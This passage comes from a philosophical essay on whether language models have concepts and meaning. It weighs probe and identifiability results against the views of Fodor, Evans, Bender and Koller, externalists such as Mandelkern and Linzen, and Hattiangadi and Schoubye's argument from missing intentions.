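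Jerry Fodor rejected both inference and recombination as conditions for having a particular concept. In *Concepts* (1998), he argued that a thinker has the concept of French if a law connects one of its mental symbols to the property of being French, whatever else it can think or infer. A probe finds only a correlation, which is weaker than a law. To explain error, Fodor had earlier added that mistaken uses of a symbol must depend on correct ones. If Occitan activates the symbol for French by mistake, breaking the symbol's link with French should also break its link with Occitan, but breaking the link with Occitan should leave the link with French intact. Researchers could test this by training a model to stop responding to one of the languages and checking whether its response to the other changes.

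Fodor's account also requires a symbol, and a direction may not be one. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to explain systematic thought or merely implement a classical system of symbols. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study in which a transformer trained on simple programs learned to keep track of variables whatever their names and values. They consider it an open question whether such mechanisms amount to a language of thought. So even on Fodor's account, which requires no particular inferences, the French direction alone doesn't show that the network has the concept.

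### What a final-layer probe adds to behaviour

The identifiability theorems have an awkward consequence for the whole argument. As Marconato and colleagues' all-or-none theorem implies, a linear property within the final layer's effective subspace is already fixed by the model's predictions. A probe confined to that subspace can only compute a weighted sum of next-token log-odds. For example, its reading for French might be

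½ log [p(et | x) / p(and | x)] + ½ log [p(la | x) / p(the | x)].

If "et" is 100 times as probable as "and", and "la" is 10 times as probable as "the", the reading is ½ × 4.61 + ½ × 2.30 ≈ 3.45. Anyone with the four probabilities could calculate it without looking inside the network.

Interventions on the final layer provide no further evidence of whether the network possesses a concept. Adding a vector a to the context vector multiplies the odds of each token y against the reference token y0 by exp(a·(g(y) − g(y0))), whatever the text. A researcher could get the same result by multiplying the model's output probabilities by these factors and rescaling them. If a probe relies on a property outside the effective subspace, the predictions neither determine that property nor depend on it, so it fails the test for use. In an ordinary language model, a linear property of the final layer therefore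 either is determined by the predictions or has no effect on them.

"Predictions" here means the exact probability of every token after every possible text, which nobody could list. A probe fitted to a few thousand texts can reveal a regularity in the model's behaviour that would take many more prompts to find, and it can suggest how the model will behave on untried prompts. But if complete behavioural evidence wouldn't show that a model has the concept of French, a final-layer probe wouldn't show it either.

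This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because two networks can make the same predictions in different ways. In 1981 Evans discussed a similar case, a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have learned a separate rule for each sentence, and another a rule for each word. Both understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker loses the rule for one name, ten sentences become unintelligible at once. Ablating a direction in a middle layer artificially causes this kind of loss. If it disrupts the model's answers about who can read a letter, what language the letter is in and how to translate it, the answers probably share a component. Ordinary predictions wouldn't reveal that shared component, which bears directly on the accounts of Peacocke and Evans.

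However, middle layers lack the guarantees of the final layer. Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes causal tests trivial in middle layers if the maps are unrestricted, and no exact identifiability theorem justifies restricting them to linear maps. Nelson and colleagues' near-identifiability theorem may cover some middle layers, but where it does, the outputs nearly fix the geometry, so a probe would again add little to what we learn from behaviour. We can learn most about a particular network from middle layers whose geometry its predictions leave undetermined, but a finding there may not hold for another network that predicts equally well.

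### Possession as capacity, or by degrees

Some philosophers would not regard the redundancy of final-layer probes as a problem. If having a concept is just being able to sort, infer and answer questions in the right ways, complete behavioural evidence would settle whether a network has it, and a probe could add nothing. Millière and Buckner describe a view of this sort by Cappelen and Dever (2025), who start from the everyday judgement that language models answer questions. They argue that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that a model answers questions also justifies saying that it has beliefs and intentions. On such a view, a network might well have the concept of French, but because of what it can do with French rather than because of the direction a probe found.

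The main objection comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If this machine has no concepts despite its perfect behaviour, then having concepts depends on how a system produces its answers, not only on its capacities. Language models don't work like this machine, since they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. But the example shows why evidence from a model's middle layers could matter even to someone who had seen all of its predictions.

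Another reply is that possession comes in degrees. A child who can recognise French but doesn't know that people in Quebec speak it has some grasp of the concept, and a network could likewise have part of a fluent adult's grasp. This fits the mixed evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict. It also weakens the third step, because even the program that counts letter combinations could possess the concept to some degree.

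A probe's accuracy doesn't measure the degree to which a network possesses a concept, either. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. Similarly, a probe for French could be 99% accurate on passages and fail on the sentence "Marie's letter is not in French". Someone who thinks possession comes in degrees would have to measure recognition, inference and recombination separately, then either justify a way of weighting them or report them as separate abilities.

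## Whether recovery up to a transformation is recovery of meaning

Tests of recognition, inference and recombination measure what a network can do, but leave open what its internal states are about. The recovery theorems seem to help here. If a context vector is a linear function of the log-posteriors for French and English, it is natural to say that the vector is about the language of the text. But the proofs never mention languages, and a simple argument suggests that the theorems don't recover meaning at all:

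1. The proofs use only the joint distribution of the latent variables and the text, together with the softmax formula.
2. Renaming the latent variables leaves that distribution unchanged.
3. The theorems therefore hold under any choice of names, with the same vectors and the same matrices.
4. So the theorems can't determine what the latent variables are about.

### The renaming argument

In an earlier example, one text in ten was French, and "Pain" was nine times as likely to open a French text as an English one. Suppose we label French 1 and English 0, and give a mathematician the probabilities without telling her what the labels mean. She can still work out that each label has a posterior of one half after "Pain", and derive the matrix that maps log-posteriors to context vectors. Her calculation would be the same if 1 meant that the writer owned a cat. Cat owners are not in fact especially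 likely to open a text with "Pain", but the proof doesn't use that fact.

The mathematician can tell the two values apart, because 1 is rare and 0 is common, but she still does not know what they are values of. An exact symmetry would also prevent her from telling which value is which, but the renaming argument does not depend on one. It therefore applies to every concept, including those with completely asymmetric roles in text.

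Theorists and experimenters supply concept names such as "gender" and "sentiment". In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues stipulate that humans can interpret the values of a concept. Park and colleagues used "king" and "queen" as a male–female pair because English speakers know what the words mean. A sentiment probe gets its name from the positive and negative labels people gave its training examples.

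The renaming argument shows that the interpretation has to come from outside the theorem, but not that there is no interpretation. Similarly, nothing in the equation F = ma determines that m is mass, and a mathematician could solve problems with it while taking m to be something else. Mechanics is still about mass, because physicists connect m to measurements made with scales and collisions.

### Newman's objection

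Bertrand Russell argued in the 1920s that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning the pattern of relations among things. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. Suppose a network's vectors for "actor", "actress", "actors" and "actresses" form a parallelogram, so that the step from "actor" to "actress" equals the step from "actors" to "actresses". We can define a relation that holds between a spoon and a river, between a coin and a cloud, and between nothing else. These four objects then have the same pattern of relations as the four vectors. If we say only that some relation among things in the world matches the relation among the vectors, we say little more than that the world contains at least four things.

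Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière used this point in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They warned that structural matches are trivial to find, so a theory that relied on them alone could make representation and meaning trivial too.

A version of the objection applies to the latent variable models. Suppose someone claims only that some latent variable makes the context and the next token conditionally independent, and that context vectors are a linear function of its log-posterior. The next token itself is such a variable. Given the next token, the context adds no information about it, so the independence assumption holds. The posterior is the next-token distribution, and Roeder and colleagues proved that, under the diversity condition, the context vector is a linear function of the logarithms of those probabilities. The claim is therefore true even if the text is a meaningless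 code. It becomes informative only when someone specifies the variable independently, for instance as the language of the text.

Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, reply to Newman in the same way. His objection works against the claim that some relation exists, but they specify the relation in both the model and the brain. They compared 14 language models with brain scans of people who read or listened to stories, and tested whether words with neighbouring vectors in a model also had neighbouring patterns of brain activity. They fitted a map from brain activity to model vectors on some words and tested it on others. In the best cases, the correct word was among the ten nearest to the predicted vector about 25% of the time. Random guessing would achieve less than 1% on the story with 1,291 different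 words, and an older type of word embedding achieved about 6%. Larger models generally matched the scans better.

Success on new words shows that the match isn't trivial, because a relation defined word by word, like the one for the spoon and the river, wouldn't extend to them. But the researchers fitted the map using about 950 labelled examples, so they supplied part of the correspondence. The scans also record responses to words, and matching two sets of such responses doesn't connect either set to what the words refer to.

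Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers Newman's objection by pointing out that the measure of similarity, cosine distance, is fixed in advance. Fixing a measure in advance does answer the objection, but parallel differences in the effective subspace would be a safer choice, because models with identical predictions share them but can have different cosine distances.

### Meaning as conceptual role

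In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on the forms of language, such as a language model, can't learn meaning. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable while a very intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus learns which replies usually follow which messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. But its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out a coconut.

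Søgaard sorts the replies by whether they credit models with grasping relations among words, referring to things, or both, and by whether they hold that internal structure or external history secures reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, base meaning on relations and argue that reference doesn't determine it in general. People understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion" without having anything to point to. They also understand that a postage stamp is roughly something a person pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered, so stamps could be made of glass or be too small to see, and ants might use pheromones as stamps. On this view, the meaning of a term is its conceptual role, its place in a network of related concepts. Reference is an optional part of that role, so the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but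 lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

Someone who holds this view can reject the renaming argument, because it relies on the assumption that there is more to know about a concept than its relations.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could reveal conceptual roles because human conceptual roles generated it. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, and to embedding theorems, which show that measurements of one quantity over time can sometimes reveal the state of a whole system. For example, one reading of a pendulum's angle doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two readings in quick succession do. Embedding theorems determine the state only up to a smooth invertible transformation, which can bend straight lines, so linear identifiability is a stronger result where its conditions hold.

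Linear identifiability helps this position by showing which relations don't depend on accidents of training. Models with the same predictions share any part of a word's conceptual role that consists of parallel differences, but they could have different concepts if angles are part of that role. The theorem also qualifies Piantadosi and Hill's claim that we can infer a model's meanings only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective. An ideal model that matches the distribution of its text exactly and satisfies the diversity condition is an exception, because the distribution then determines all the linear relations among its final-layer vectors.

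A conceptual role also includes inferences and actions, but the theorems cover only vectors and next-token probabilities. Defenders of this view would therefore have to show that the linear relations contribute to inference. They would also have to decide whether words such as "left" mean the same in a mirrored world, where their relations to other words are unchanged. If the meanings differ, the words' roles must include links to perception that text doesn't supply.

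In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object that roles don't determine meaning even for logical words. The role of "and" consists of the inferences that Peacocke required for the concept of conjunction. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output is on only if both inputs are on, but the same input-output table could describe bright and dim lights. They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins express propositions, and they deny that those sentences do.

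A conceptual-role theorist can answer that the sentences also get their meanings from their roles, and that an isolated gate has almost no role. The objection therefore depends on a reason to deny that the sentences have meaning, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reason is the absence of intentions.

### What the latent variables track

Causal theories of meaning rely on the premise that the latent variables generated the text, which the renaming argument leaves aside. If the language a text is written in satisfies the theorem's assumptions, a network's vectors covary with that language, whatever anyone calls it. On a causal theory, this connection could make the vectors about that language, and the label would only describe what they are already about.

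Several links in the causal chain behind a text covary with it, which makes it difficult to tell which one a network's state tracks. If rain leads a diarist to believe that it rained, and the belief leads her to write about umbrellas, the state could track the weather, her belief, or just her verbal habits. Williams considers a similar chain from coconuts to the word "coconut" to a network's state. He sees a serious obstacle in how often people write about things that are absent, false or fictional.

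The log-posterior formula assumes that, given the latent variable, the text so far carries no further information about the next token. Suppose the day was dry but the diarist mistakenly believes it rained. Even given that the day was dry, the word "drenched" early in her entry makes "umbrella" more likely later, so the weather violates the assumption. Her belief fits the assumption better, but it also violates it if she is lying, because a lie at the start makes a consistent lie later more likely, whatever she believes. The variable closest to the text, which is what she is disposed to write, therefore fits the assumption best.

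The logarithm in the formula also helps distinguish the candidates. Suppose it rains on half of all days, diarists are right about it nine times in ten, and the weather affects the text only through their beliefs. If the posterior probability of the belief in rain is q given the text, the posterior probability of rain is 0.1 + 0.8q. As q approaches 1, the log-odds of the belief keep growing, but the log-odds of rain level off near 2.20, as they did for the earlier source with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A vector that is linear in the log-odds of the belief is therefore not linear in the log-odds of rain. Researchers who knew the source could use this difference to check which of the two a network tracks, provided that the tokens almost fully reveal the belief, since otherwise the formula fails for the belief as well. The test would be difficult when people are nearly always right, because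 the two sets of log-odds then differ only at extreme posteriors.

Linear identifiability thus provides a precise form of covariation, and some reason to think that the vectors covary with beliefs or habits rather than with the world. A causal theorist who claims that the vectors are about rain would have to explain why rain, an earlier link in the causal chain, determines their content. Facts that never vary in the corpus need a different treatment, because nothing covaries with a constant. If Warsaw was Poland's capital the whole time people were writing the training text, a causal theorist has to consider what they would have written if the capital had been elsewhere.

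### Reference inherited from a community

According to externalists, reference depends on facts outside a speaker's mind, such as the history of a word. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, a logic student who texts the same sentence. The ants' pattern is meaningless, but Luke has made a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is this false one, so his beliefs can't connect the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the connection to the chain of uses that leads from Luke back to Peano. A language model's training text consists of words with such histories, and they argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

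They leave open whether language models belong to a speech community in the right way. To make it plausible that the models do, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for text, and who gradually learns to hold normal conversations. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy, despite his isolation, can refer to Peano.

If externalism is right, linear identifiability doesn't determine what a network's words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, the two planets could have produced the same texts. Two networks that matched those texts, one trained on each planet, would make the same predictions, and their context vectors would be linearly related if the networks met the diversity condition. On an externalist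 view, though, "water" would refer to H₂O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar case, a language called English* that has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English* would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English, and conclude that models are not sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same and still hold that the words would differ in meaning, because their histories differ.

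Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone doesn't determine what it refers to. To explain why "water" refers to one thing rather than another, an externalist has to cite a difference between them. The history of the word on Earth includes H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why "water" doesn't refer to XYZ. But every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen, so the same history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen.

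Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists would help, since they might reserve "water" for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory the purity they require depends on the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, and it's hard to see how they could do that without beliefs or an ability to tell those uses from the others.

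This objection concerns how a word first acquires its reference, and it applies equally to human speakers. If earlier speakers have settled that "water" refers to H₂O, a language model only needs to inherit that reference. The harder question for models is what inheriting it requires. Ostertag points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired externalism, required each speaker to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't inherit the reference. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts both. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention could at most be implicit, like that of young children, and leave open whether models can have it.

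Søgaard thinks a purely external account is too permissive, because it would imply that a model understands all the words in its training text even if it has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept that such a model understands nothing, because their claim is about reference, and Luke also refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him.

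Søgaard also objects that a network's final state depends partly on its random initial weights, so external factors don't determine it. Identifiability does matter here, because if two training runs end with the same predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, the initial weights can change their final-layer vectors only by an invertible linear map. The objection still applies to earlier layers and to runs that end with different predictions.

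### Correspondences that a network uses

A structural match could contribute to meaning if the network depends on it. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two conditions. The network's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones.

Neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone could map those colours to objects in a person's surroundings, but no process in the brain responds to the colours. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies.

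There is some evidence that language models respond to relations between vectors. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the vector that a model added when it answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital. Adding the same vector in a context about China led the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism must be more complicated than a single addition.

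It is harder to establish whether a model's success depends on the world, because it isn't clear what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people, unaware of the change, go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then names the wrong capital but predicts the text correctly. Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it is performing. Next-token training rewards "Warsaw" because it is the likely continuation, and would reward it even if it were false. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an answer because it is true. Models trained only on next-token prediction should therefore count as successful when they predict text well.

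Søgaard objects to the related view that only chatbots trained with human feedback can refer. Suppose a model is already so good that the feedback leaves its weights unchanged. The chatbot would refer but an identical copy of the original model wouldn't, which he considers absurd. The same objection applies to Williams, since on his account the copies would have different tasks. Williams could reply that duplicates can differ because of their histories, as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one.

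Even a model whose only task is prediction could use facts about the world as an intermediate step, or it could rely on the statistics of text, which resemble the world because people write about it. To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes altering a layer's geometry to fit more closely either the true capitals or the cities most often mentioned with each country. Australia and Nigeria, for example, may be mentioned more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. If the change toward the true capitals improved performance more, the model would probably be using the facts.

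Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They moved the internal states for place names away from the values that matched the true coordinates, and two models' answers about which country a city is in became less accurate. As Williams notes, however, they didn't compare this drop in accuracy with changes in how well the models fit text statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

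At the final layer, identifiability determines the test's result in advance. Given the diversity condition, the context vectors there are a linear function of next-token log-odds. If a model already predicts text perfectly, any edit that changes those log-odds worsens its predictions, even if it moves the vectors closer to a map of the world. Evidence that a model uses real geography as an intermediate step would therefore have to come from earlier layers.

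Søgaard believes that language models already meet Shea's conditions. He cites studies in which models performed better when their geometry was more similar to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. That correlation doesn't rule out the alternative explanation, since a model that captures the statistics of text better would also resemble the world more. Søgaard distinguishes reference to the world from reference to representations of it, such as the vectors of an image model, and claims evidence only for the second.

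### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an output has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The others can all see that it is a baseball bat, so they think that is what she means. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

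Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions rather than another. They think an implicit intention is enough, without explicit thoughts about language. Having that intention just means that a thought with a certain content explains what the speaker says.

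They give several reasons to think that language models lack even implicit intentions. Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning. A transformer performs the same kind of computation on text as on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it indicates that its vectors stand for words. A model also encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

The point about "bat" holds for the vector that a model looks up for each token, but not for the vectors it computes from the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the language model BERT in which vectors for different senses of a word formed separate clusters. Identifiability supports this reply, because if the two senses lead to different next-token probabilities, every model that makes those predictions must compute different context vectors after them. But a vector that distinguishes two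 senses needn't be about animals or sporting equipment, so the general point about infinitely many interpretations remains.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have would be about correlations between tokens, and any intentions would be to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against arguments of this form, which they call the "redescription fallacy". A training objective isn't a complete description of what the trained system does, and later training can give the system other functions. They conclude that researchers often have to study the trained network to find out what it can do.

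Piantadosi and Hill think that language models have intentions in one sense, because their words come from internal states with conceptual roles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that those states have the right content. But by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, a model would have something close to an implicit intention if a state that represented the animal caused it to write "bat". Their argument therefore depends on the premise that no state of the model represents animals, which conceptual-role theorists and defenders of structural correspondence dispute. Linear identifiability can't settle that dispute, because it shows only that equivalent models distinguish the same contexts. To refute the argument, someone would have to show what makes one of the model's states represent an animal, and that this state causes the model to write the word.
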